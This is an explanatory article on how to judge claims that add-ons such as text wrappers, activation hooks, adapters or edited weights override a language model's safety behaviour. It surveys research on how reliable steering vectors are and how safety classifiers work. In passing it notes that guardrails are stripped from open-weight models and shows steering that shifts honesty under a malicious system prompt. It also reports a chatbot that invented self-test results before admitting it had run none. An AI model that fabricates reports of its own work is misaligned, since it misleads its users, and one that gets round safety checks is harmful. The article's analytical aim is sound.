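# How to judge claims that an add-on overrides a language model's safety behaviour from inside

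## The claim and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Before releasing a model, developers normally train it to handle harmful requests in a particular way, mainly by refusing them. This is the model's safety behaviour. An add-on is anything someone attaches to the finished model to change its output. Some people claim that their add-on overrides the safety behaviour from inside, meaning that it changes the model's own computation and doesn't just reword the request.

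The claim appears in forum posts, advertisements and research papers. Forum posts announce that some module or method has taken over a model's "core cognitive framework", usually with screenshots of a chat in which the model's output affirms this. Sellers promise that their software unlocks any model, whichever company made it. Researchers publish papers on activation steering, in which they add a chosen list of numbers to those a model computes partway through its processing and measure how the replies change. The papers usually include measurements and often code, while the forum posts usually include neither. A pair of replies, one from before the add-on was applied and one from after, looks much the same in all these settings, so the pair alone cannot show which claim to believe. A reader first has to know which parts of the model the add-on could have had access to.

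### One request, from text to reply

Suppose a customer types "Suggest a soup for a cold day" into a cooking app that runs on a language model. The app adds a system prompt before the customer's message. This is a block of standing instructions that the app's maker wrote and the customer normally doesn't see, such as "Answer in two sentences. Recommend vegetarian dishes." The app also includes any earlier turns of the conversation, and the model receives all of this as a single run of text.

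Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and looks up a vector, a long row of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each layer the model takes the vector for a token together with the vectors for the tokens before it, computes a correction, and adds the correction on:

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + f_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

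Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is that layer's computation. The vectors $h$ are the model's activations. The weights are the numbers that training has fixed inside $f_\ell$, the lookup at the start and the scoring at the end. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR report on WXXI News, compares weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also distinguishes weights, which are a model's parameters, from activations, which are its intermediate computations.

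The weights are the same whether the customer asks about soup or about tax, while the activations are new for every request. Changing the weights therefore affects every later conversation with that copy of the model, but a change to the activations has to be made again each time the model runs.

At the top of the stack the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token on the list. Only that last vector feeds the prediction directly, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, point out; the earlier positions matter because they have shaped it. Sampling comes next. The software turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them:

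$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours the top scores. With only two candidates, "leek" with a logit of 2 and "tomato" with a logit of 1, the software picks "leek" about 73% of the time at $T=1$, 88% at $T=0.5$ and 62% at $T=2$. The model is the same in all three cases. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end and the customer sees a reply.

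A language model with no add-on can respond differently to the same request sent twice, refusing it once and answering it the other time. If a model refuses a borderline request seven times in ten, it answers the other three times without an add-on, and a screenshot of one of those answers would look like a successful override.

### Where refusals come from

None of the steps above contains a part that does the refusing. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay on the forum LessWrong for people who believe they have found something extraordinary in a chatbot, explains how a model acquires this behaviour. A model starts out as a text predictor. Given "chili recipe" at that stage, it might write a recipe, or it might continue with "chowder recipe, corn recipe" and a page count, because text on the web often runs that way. Developers then put it through what the essay calls post-training,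 which makes it answer reliably as one character and makes that character do things people like. Human raters or other models score huge numbers of replies, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Models learn to refuse in the same way. According to WXXI News, large numbers of workers teach the big companies' models when and how to refuse, but some harmful requests still get through, and users complain that the models turn down innocent ones. This training produces weights that give high scores to the opening words of a refusal when the text resembles the harmful requests in the training. Because a refusal depends on the text, rewording a request can sometimes get a model to comply, without any access to the model's insides.

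Safety behaviour is also no longer limited to refusing. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, OpenAI reports progress both in "safely completing unsafe requests" and in avoiding needless refusals. If someone asks how to stay awake for five nights before an exam, a model might explain the dangers and offer a study plan. That reply contains no refusal, but it may be exactly what the developer trained the model to give.

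Deployed products often add another safety layer outside the model. *Path to Astra*, published the same month, describes OpenAI's approach of combining trained refusals with system-level safety classifiers and detection after the fact. A classifier here is a separate program that examines an exchange and flags or blocks it. Anthropic's post on next-generation Constitutional Classifiers describes a two-stage system for its Claude models. A probe that takes little compute reads Claude's activations to screen all traffic, and anything suspicious goes to a more powerful classifier. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations. Both companies can read the activations because they run the models on their own machines, where the classifiers also run. An add-on attached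 to the model leaves these classifiers in place.

A count of refusals in a finished product thus combines those from the model and those from its guard. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Whoever runs the system can do this easily, because a blocking guard replaces the model's reply with a fixed message, so each refusal comes from only one of them. In one comparison, two guarded systems had similar totals, refusing 100 and 91 of 100 requests. The guard produced 99 of the refusals in the first system but none in the second, where all 91 came from the model.

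When a hosted product refuses less after some change, the change may have affected the guard, the model, or both. An add-on may also have altered the model even if the product goes on refusing, because the refusals may now come from the guard. A test on a bare, downloaded model is weak evidence about a product that wraps the same model in classifiers.

### Five kinds of add-on and the access each needs

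Teaching slides from UC San Diego list six ways to change what a model produces, from training a new model down to changing the prompt. Sorting add-ons by where they act in the model's computation is more useful for judging a claim.

| Add-on | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text wrapper | The text on its way to the model, or the reply on its way back | Any text interface, a public chat page included |
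| Decoding module | The choice of the next token, after the model has computed its logits | The logits at every step; customers of a hosted model get only the settings that the provider offers, such as temperature |
| Activation hook | The activations, while the model runs | Control of the program that runs the model |
| Adapter | The layers' computation, through a small set of extra trained weights | The model's weights, or a fine-tuning service (further training on the customer's own examples) that the provider runs |
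| Edited weights | The stored weights themselves | The weight files, and a machine on which to run the changed copy |

Edited weights are an "add-on" only in a loose sense, because editing changes the model file itself rather than attaching something to it. The table includes them because sellers and forum posters rarely distinguish them from the other add-ons.

Suppose somebody wants the cooking app to recommend leek soup every time. A text wrapper could add "prefer leeks" to each message. A decoding module could favour the token "leek" when the next token is selected. A hook could add a vector that pushes the activations towards leeks, an adapter could hold the results of extra training on leek recipes, and an engineer could make a similar change permanently in the model's own weights. The customer sees the same recommendation in every case and cannot tell from it which method was used.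 Someone who hears that a "module" is responsible should ask which row of the table it belongs to, and then whether its maker had the access that method requires.

Most writers agree that black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, and that white-box access includes the weights and activations, but they use "grey-box" differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to logits and activations as well as the ability to fine-tune. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also includes sampling probabilities and some activation patterns, but puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category with source code and documentation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies the term to a firm that deploys another company's model and has its prompts and logs but none of its weights. A claimant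 with "grey-box access" may therefore have worked with the model's activations or never seen them, so it is better to ask exactly what the person could read and what they could change.

An activation hook is code inside the running program. After layer 20, for example, has computed its vectors, the hook alters them and passes them to layer 21. A customer with a text-only interface sends a message over a network as text, perhaps with a temperature setting. The provider's server runs every layer and sends text back. The customer's own code never runs between layers 20 and 21, and the message format has no slot for a vector. If the customer types an instruction to install a module at layer 20, the model receives the instruction as tokens. It may well reply that the module is now active, but a model's description of its own workings is weak evidence about them.

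A "hook" that works through a chat page is therefore a text wrapper, whatever its maker calls it. It may still change what the model does, sometimes by a lot, but the claim that it works "from inside" is false. Most companies that sell a product on top of somebody else's model are also limited to working from outside. The firm in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, for example, has the prompts and the logs, but that access does not let it insert anything between two layers.

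There are exceptions. Some providers fine-tune a model on a customer's data, which can amount to the provider installing an adapter. Developers also sometimes give outside evaluators deeper access, though *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access as often limited to a black-box interface and dependent on the developer's discretion. Anyone who claims to have put a hook into a closed model should be able to name the arrangement that allowed it.

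### Why a changed internal state proves nothing

Any text changes a language model's internal state, and even adding "please" to "Suggest a soup" is enough to change it. A defender of the claim may fall back on the weaker claim that the text wrapper changes the model's internal state, which is true but doesn't distinguish the wrapper from any other text.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved a precise version of this for decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final vector at the last token when a model with weights $\theta$ reads the prompt $s$. Their theorem states that, with probability one over the random weights from which training starts,

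$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta).$$

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different final vectors. Weights drawn at random therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one, and ordinary training by gradient descent does not move them into it. The team also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same final vector.

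The theorem has limits. An engineer can build a model in which two prompts produce the same internal state, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector, and the guarantee does not cover quantised models, whose weights are rounded to save memory. The theorem also does not set a minimum size for the difference between two states, which may be too small to affect the reply. But if practically every prompt produces its own internal state, the fact that a particular prompt did so does not distinguish it from an ordinary request. Even a recording that shows a change in the activations would not support the claim of an override unless it showed a change that the text of the prompt does not account for.

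Forum moderators have come to a similar view after reading many of these reports. *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes how LessWrong, a forum where researchers and amateurs discuss AI, reviews every new user's first submission and publishes the ones it rejects, usually with an explanation. One of the standard reasons for rejection is a complete misunderstanding of how language models work. In a more recent notice, the moderators rule out basic case studies of conversations with models. They explain that the content is almost always very similar, that users are usually wrong about its novelty, and that it is easy to get a model into various modes of conversation, so a transcript is "not actually strong evidence of anything interesting".

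*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* offers an explanation for the last point. Models are very good at inferring from small cues what sort of conversation a user wants, and post-training rewards them for providing it, so a user who asks leading questions about a hidden framework gets replies about one.

The moderators' policy is a way to sort many posts, though, and does not prove any individual post wrong. They concede in their notice that they have not necessarily looked at a given case in detail, because several arrive every day, and *[New] Rejected Content Section* calls the team's judgement fallible and invites authors to object. A rejected post may contain a true claim, but its author would need evidence other than the chat to show it.

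Some claims of an override from inside are true, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them all. Outsiders have removed the safety training from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the altered versions have answered requests that the originals refused, according to press tests in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) and reporting by WXXI News. The Irish Times adds that this is not easy to do to closed systems such as Claude or ChatGPT, whose internals outsiders cannot reach.

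## How a real internal intervention works and how reliably it changes behaviour

In activation steering, a hook adds a fixed vector, the steering vector, to one layer's activations while the model produces its reply. Researchers have tested the method on many open-weight models and published both successes and failures, so it is a good guide to what a real internal intervention can do.

### Building a steering vector

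Suppose the maker of the cooking app wants its replies to have a formal tone. The first step is to collect pairs of examples that differ in formality and as little else as possible, such as "We recommend simmering the leeks" and "Just let the leeks bubble away". *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes how its researchers produced examples in bulk for another harmless trait, a preference for owls. They wrote 20 questions, five system prompts that encouraged the preference, and five that encouraged a contrasting one, such as a preference for eagles. The model Qwen3.5-9B answered every question five times under each prompt, which gave 500 candidate replies on each side before filtering.

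The app's maker then runs the model on all the examples, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the casual average from the formal average:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i^{+}) - a(x_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $a(x_i^{+})$ is the activation for the formal text in pair $i$ and $a(x_i^{-})$ is the activation for the casual one. The two texts in a pair also differ in length, vocabulary and so on, but these accidental differences tend to cancel over many pairs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely depending on the examples drawn. With 200 to 500 examples, the vectors were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (a similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles).

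Averaging does not remove a difference that all the pairs share. If every formal example is also longer, the vector will partly represent length. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions as examples and randomised whether A or B marked the answer that showed the behaviour, since otherwise the vector might have represented the letter A.

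The last step takes place while the model is running. The hook takes the activation $h$ at the chosen layer and passes on

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive $\alpha$ should make the reply more formal, a negative one should make it more casual, and zero leaves it alone. The later layers then process $h'$ in place of $h$.

### A worked example with three numbers

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the formal examples average $(2,1,1)$ and the casual ones $(1,1,1)$, so that $v=(1,0,0)$. During a reply the activation is $h=(1,0,2)$, and the hook adds the vector with $\alpha=3$:

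$$h' = (1,0,2) + 3\,(1,0,0) = (4,0,2)$$

The model now chooses between two tokens, "formal" and "casual". It computes each token's logit by multiplying the activation by that token's readout weights and adding up the results. The weights are $(0.5,0,0)$ for "formal" and $(0,0,0.5)$ for "casual". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Strength | Logit for "formal" | Logit for "casual" | Probability of "formal" |
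|---|---|---|---|
| α = −3 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| α = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| α = 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| α = 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The prompt, the weights and the temperature are the same in every row, so the added vector caused the whole change from 0.38 to 0.73. Even at $\alpha=3$, the software draws "casual" about 27% of the time.

In the example, the readout comes straight after the hook, but in a real model dozens of layers may come between them, and their computations are not simple sums. A stronger push at layer 20 therefore does not necessarily have a stronger effect on the reply, and sometimes it has the opposite effect.

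### Layer, token position and strength

Whoever steers the model must choose where to add the vector and how much of it to add ($\alpha$). In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, the researchers scaled the vector to length one and added it at layer 40, which left half the network to act on the change. They added it at every token position and always took the top-scoring token, so that any difference between two outputs came from $\alpha$ alone. They also ran the procedure with $\alpha=0$ to check whether the set-up itself changed the replies.

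Steering usually works best at middle layers. Tan and colleagues suggest that each layer works at a different level of abstraction and that steering succeeds where that level matches the behaviour. They chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and found that the best layer hardly changed between behaviours. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tried all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Steering worked best at layer 26 for honesty and around layer 29 for compassion, and worked poorly at the earliest and latest layers.

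Token position can matter just as much. A hook can change the activations for every token, including those in the prompt, or only for tokens in the reply. In one of Herbster and colleagues' tests, the model's honesty score averaged 24 out of 100 without steering. Adding the vector at every token raised the score to 75, but adding the same vector at the same layer and strength only to the reply tokens raised it to 38.

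Values of $\alpha$ from different papers are comparable only if the vectors are on the same scale. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, $\alpha=4$ would mean a push of length four. Herbster and colleagues scaled their vector to the average distance between the two sets of examples, so $\alpha=4$ means a push of four times that distance. A claimant who reports only "strength 4" has not given enough information to repeat the test.

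### Other internal routes

Researchers can also find a direction with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. They then look at which texts activate each feature. If one is active mainly on formal letters, they can turn it up by adding its direction to $h$. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that such changes often have unpredictable side effects, and mentions the AxBench benchmark, in which plain prompting steered models better.

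The best-known kind of adapter, LoRA, stores its change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a pair of matrices with an inner dimension of 8 has 65,536 in total. Braun's (2026) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, classes adapters as a form of fine-tuning and steering as a way of controlling the model during use. The plain form of steering adds the same vector whatever the input, while an adapter's contribution depends on the input. A seller who describes a downloadable "module" for an open-weight model may plausibly mean an adapter.

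### How often steering works as intended

Most early papers on steering reported average effects. Tan and colleagues also looked at individual inputs, testing two models on 40 datasets, each for a different behaviour. For every question, they took the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. The line rises if the steering vector works as intended and falls if it has the reverse effect.

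For several behaviours, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on nearly half the inputs, and many behaviours barely changed. For some behaviours the vector worked better when the desired answer was labelled B, and for others when it was labelled A, even though the researchers had balanced the letters in the examples. A demonstration that always put the desired answer under the favoured letter would have made the vector look more effective than it was. The vectors usually still worked after a change to the system prompt or the user's message, but on average less well, and for several behaviours they were brittle.

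Even a large shift in logits may not change the reply. If steering moves the difference between the two logits from −3 to −1, the probability of the desired answer rises from about 5% to 27%, but software that always picks the top-scoring token would still give the other answer.

Braun and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 of these behaviours. They wrote the training examples in seven formats, built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500. All seven formats moved the average in the intended direction, but about a third of individual samples moved the wrong way, from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst. Vectors for the same behaviour built from different formats sometimes pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet performed about equally well. This makes it hard to say that any one vector is the single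 direction for its behaviour in the model.

The vector worked better for behaviours where the individual pairs differed in similar directions and the two sets of activations overlapped little along the vector. Braun's thesis explains the failures by saying that a single straight line is a poor approximation of a behaviour that the model represents in a more complicated way. For example, if making a recipe formal moves the activations in one direction and making a joke formal moves them in another, the average of the two may not work well for either.

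Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found instead that the separation between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with success ($r=-0.045$, $p=0.756$). They tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing to personality traits and imitations of Marie Curie. They added each vector at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the replies showed the behaviour. As the strength increased, the scores typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout.

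The two results may conflict less than they seem. Braun and colleagues measured the gap between the two sets relative to the spread within each, whereas Bas and Novak used only the size of the gap. A wide gap is little help if both sets are so spread out that they overlap. Bas and Novak's measure is also unclear, because they describe it in one place as a gap between activations and in another as a gap between trait scores. They also scored free text, while Braun and colleagues measured logits on multiple-choice questions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) supports Braun and colleagues' result. It reports that simple measures of separation correlated with steerability across several model families, even with major confounders controlled for. Separation relative to spread is probably a useful warning sign, but it cannot replace testing the model's replies.

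Bas and Novak also compared steering a model with simply telling it to play the part. The scores, out of 100, differed a lot by type of behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that a vector can change a model's manner but can't supply the facts that a good imitation of Marie Curie needs. The advantage in the first two rows is only two or three points and comes from a single judge model, so it is safer to call those results a tie. They tested one model at one layer, and some of the low scores might improve at another layer.

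Da Silva and colleagues tested how well steering methods carry over to other models, using up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Two of their methods, function vectors and task vectors, are related to the method above. Both compress a set of worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, into a vector that should let the model do the task without seeing any examples. The researchers counted a combination of model and task as a success if the vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples in its prompt. Function vectors succeeded in 20% of combinations with the default settings and 52% after an extensive search for better ones. Task vectors succeeded in 35%. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, unlike in Tan and colleagues' results, so a setting that works on one model can't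 be relied on to work on another.

The third method, DoLa, chooses the next token by comparing the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. The original paper reported that it raised Llama 7B's score on one measure of truthfulness from 0.41 to 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues found that the original scoring had left out a step that turns the values into probabilities, an omission that can favour or penalise longer answers. With the step restored, the score was 0.52. DoLa still changed the model's output, but the scoring error had roughly doubled the apparent gain. Of nine other models, only Pythia clearly improved, and Qwen 2 72B's score fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

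*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines why steering fails by grouping failed prompts according to their activations. In the most common group, which makes up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the activations already pointed away from the steering direction. The researchers take this to mean that the model did not encode the concept for those prompts. In another 10% to 35% of failures, the activations looked the same as in successful cases, and the desired token ranked second to fifth.

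A vector that changes a model's output may not do what its name suggests. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), researchers kept a task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not switch with them. This is consistent with the vector favouring particular output words rather than changing how the model handled the task. In one of the two models, comparison vectors of the same size worked at least as well as the intended one, which is why a test needs control vectors.

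### Directions that detect a behaviour but push against it

The usual method assumes that a direction that separates formal texts from casual ones will also make the model's text more formal when someone adds it to the model's activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions for which this is false. In Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, they studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each of five concepts, including truthfulness and short-sightedness, they looked for heads whose vector separated positive from negative examples well. They then steered each of these heads separately at more than 40 strengths.

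In all 15 combinations of model and concept, the researchers found heads whose vectors had the opposite of the intended effect, and they selected three from each combination for closer study. One vector in Qwen detected an interest in wealth with an AUC of 0.97, meaning that it scored a random positive example above a random negative one 97% of the time. But the more of it the researchers added, the less interest in wealth the model's answers showed. Tan and colleagues found reversals on only some inputs, whereas these vectors reversed the average effect, and did so consistently across strengths.

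A change to the three-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose formal texts still have a high first number, but the readout weights for "formal" are $(-0.5,1,0)$, so the formality comes from the second number. The first number is still a good sign of formality in ordinary text, because it tends to be high when the second one is. With $h=(1,0,2)$, the logit for "formal" is −0.5 and its probability is 0.18. Adding $3v$ lowers the logit to −2 and the probability to 0.05. The model becomes less formal because the hook raises the first number without raising the second.

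Torop and colleagues also found a way to spot such vectors without generating any text. They steered one head and checked whether later heads responded as if the concept were present or absent. This check classified 81% of 90 selected vectors correctly. They then used it to decide which signs to flip in Inference-Time Intervention, an established method that steers the heads which best detect a concept. Results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The 45 inverted vectors prove that such heads exist, but are weak evidence of how common they are, because the researchers looked for the strongest reversals. The improvement from flipping signs is better evidence that these heads matter in practice.

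*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) identifies the directions in which a small change to the steering vector affects behaviour most. Keeping only the part of a standard vector that lay along these directions reversed the behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. A corrected vector did better than the standard one in all 25 free-text conditions tested, so some of the unreliability may come from how the standard vector is built rather than from steering itself.

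These results show that finding a direction inside a model that "represents" a behaviour does not prove that an add-on controls that behaviour, though claimants commonly make this inference. Finding such a direction does not even establish whether the add-on will increase or reduce the behaviour.

### Steering against a malicious system prompt

Herbster and colleagues used steering as a defence. In their honesty test, the system prompt gives the model a role and describes a mistake it has made, such as overlooking a security flaw in a code review. The person affected then asks about it. One version of the prompt ends by telling the model to report truthfully, and the other ends by telling it to deflect. The compassion test compares warm with dismissive replies to people in distress. The researchers built each vector from 50 training scenarios or prompts. A judge model then scored the replies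 to 112 new scenarios for honesty and 40 new prompts for compassion.

| Condition, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 |
| Malicious system prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 |
| Malicious system prompt, steering at every token | 62–77 | 71–78 |

The ranges cover three methods. One is the fixed addition described above. The other two change a token's activation only when it falls on the wrong side of a threshold $m$. One of these moves it to a set target $s$:

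$$h' = h + (s-\rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{if } \rho < m, \qquad h' = h \quad \text{otherwise}$$

Here $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length one and $\rho$ is how far $h$ extends along it. With $\hat v=(1,0,0)$, a threshold of 2 and a target of 4, the hook moves $(1,0,2)$ to $(4,0,2)$ but leaves $(3,0,2)$ unchanged. The remaining method moves the activation by an amount that grows with its distance from the threshold. The two selective methods generally damaged the model's other abilities less than the fixed addition did, and produced less repetition in long conversations.

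This is good evidence that an internal intervention can outweigh an instruction in the text. The malicious prompt was the same with and without steering, so it cannot explain the rise in honesty from 24 to 75. The effect also appeared in a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, and in situations the vector was not built for. On MASK, a public honesty benchmark, the selective methods raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had lowered another copy's score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and a vector from the original model raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%. Both scores are well above 56.3%, so the vector made the model more honest on this benchmark than it had been before fine-tuning.

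The scores in the table are for the best layer and strength the researchers found in a broad search, and such scores tend to be better than those from a fresh test. The honesty score also stayed well below the 93 that the model reached with a good system prompt.

### What "reliable control" could mean

An average improvement is too weak a standard for reliable control. Suppose a vector raises a formality score by 2 points on two thirds of questions and lowers it by 1 point on the rest. The average gain is 1 point, even though a third of the replies became less formal. Braun and colleagues found that vectors with a positive average effect had the opposite effect on about a third of inputs. A claim of reliable control should therefore give the share of inputs on which behaviour moved in each direction, measured on questions the claimant did not use to build the vector or choose its settings.

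A claim should also specify the conditions under which it holds. A well-supported claim might be that a certain vector, added to a certain model at layer 20 with $\alpha=3$, makes replies to new cooking questions more formal in 92 cases out of 100 and less formal in 3, with the text still readable. The claimant should report results at several strengths, including zero and negative ones, because readers can't tell from a single strength whether the direction is reversed or whether the effect peaked at a lower strength. The vector should be tested again if the model, behaviour or prompt format changes. None of the studies above supports a claim that one vector, or one setting, controls every model.

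The success rate an intervention needs depends on the claim being made. A developer who relies on steering to keep an assistant honest needs it to work on nearly every request, and the published results fall short of that. For a researcher who claims only that an internal change *can* alter a behaviour, a vector that works on 60% of inputs may be enough if the comparison is sound. Sellers and forum posters often present evidence that a change can work, usually a few successful replies, as if it showed that the change works reliably.

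## Stating the claim precisely and checking that the change happened inside the model

The sentence "this add-on overrides the model's safety behaviour from inside" combines four statements:

1. The model's outputs with the add-on on differ from those it would have given with the add-on off.
2. The add-on produced this difference by altering the model's weights or activations directly, and not just the text or the choice of tokens.
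3. The mechanism that the claimant names, such as a particular steering vector, caused the difference.
4. The add-on changes how the model handles harmful requests, and does so reliably.

Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others. A text wrapper may reliably make a model refuse less often without access to its activations. A hook may alter the activations without changing a word of the reply. If a hook changes the reply with a vector labelled "honesty", but a random vector of the same length would have changed it just as much, the change is internal but the label is wrong.

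DeepLatch, an invented product, is advertised on its website as something that "takes over the decision layer of any AI". The site shows two screenshots. In one, a model refuses to list poisonous garden mushrooms. In the other, with DeepLatch on, the model lists them and adds that its restrictions are gone.

The screenshots show two different replies to one question. A model's replies vary between attempts even without an add-on, so the screenshots are weak evidence that DeepLatch changed the output at all. The website presents them as proof of its other claims too. "Decision layer" suggests an internal change, but the screenshots don't show where the change took place. The model may have produced the line about restrictions because earlier text suggested it, so that line doesn't confirm the mechanism. "Any AI" is a claim about reliability, but it rests on one question to one model. The question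 was also harmless, so the original refusal was a mistake, and correcting it isn't evidence of how DeepLatch affects replies to harmful requests.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

How much a reader can check depends on what the claimant provides.

| What the reader has | Did outputs change? | Was the change internal? | Did the named mechanism cause it? | Is it reliable on safety behaviour? |
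|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Hardly: anyone can edit one or pick it from many attempts | No | No | No |
| Full transcript | Only that these replies occurred, if it is genuine | No, but the text may expose a wrapper | No | No |
| Hosted demonstration with an on/off switch | Yes, for the service as a whole | No | No | Yes, for the service as a whole |
| The add-on, plus an interface to the unmodified model | Yes, against the reader's own baseline | No, but the reader may find that text alone is enough | No | Yes, for the version behind the interface |
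| Full access to weights and code | Yes | Yes | Yes, with control interventions | Yes, with enough new requests |

"Yes" means that a careful tester could settle the matter with that access, not that having the access settles it.

In a hosted demonstration, the seller controls what happens both when the add-on is on and when it is off. "Off" might add a system prompt that makes the model unusually cautious, and "on" might send the request to a different model. A reader with access to the unmodified model can at least check its behaviour independently. If the reader can also see the text that the add-on sends, and typing that text into the unmodified model has the same effect, the text is enough to explain the effect without an internal change. Failure to reproduce the effect is much weaker evidence for an internal change, since the add-on may also send hidden text or use a different temperature.

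*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outsiders seldom get further than this with a commercial product. Some interfaces also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to particular tokens. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven providers in March 2025 and found that four returned no log probabilities and none returned more than the top 20 at each step. Log probabilities can show that the model's output distribution has changed, but they do not include its activations.

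### A model's own account of its state

Many demonstrations rely on the model's announcement that it is now unlocked, which may mean little. One user reported asking a chatbot to evaluate instructions meant to improve its behaviour by testing them on itself. The chatbot produced sample replies from "before" and "after" each instruction and rated every instruction 7.5 or 8 out of 10. In a separate window, its behaviour bore little relation to these results. When the user expressed discontent, the next rating dropped to between 5.5 and 6.5. The chatbot eventually admitted that it had run no experiments.

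That admission is also only text, and it may have been a response to the user's obvious doubts. The separate window provides better evidence because the user could compare the reported behaviour with the chatbot's actual behaviour there. The chatbot could not have run the tests within the conversation, since it could not remove the instruction from the text it was reading and answer again without it. This is one person's account and gives no counts, but anyone can make the same comparison.

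Models are also unreliable about simpler facts. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models for their own technical specifications, such as parameter count, and got correct answers less than 5% of the time. When a system prompt gave three of the models another company's identity, they usually claimed it.

Researchers have found some evidence that models can report on their internals. In concept injection, they steer a model with the vector for a known concept and ask whether it notices anything unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method and found that models could sometimes answer accurately, though in a setting unlike ordinary use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their internals as mixed, and any such ability as narrow and unreliable.

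*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites work which found that models cannot reliably distinguish an intervention on their internal states from a manipulation of their input. A model might therefore correctly report that something odd has happened without helping us tell whether the add-on is a hook or a text wrapper.

If a model denies or doesn't mention an add-on, that is also weak evidence that the add-on isn't working. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. The researchers could still read the state from the model's activations where the answer formed, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports of the state than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

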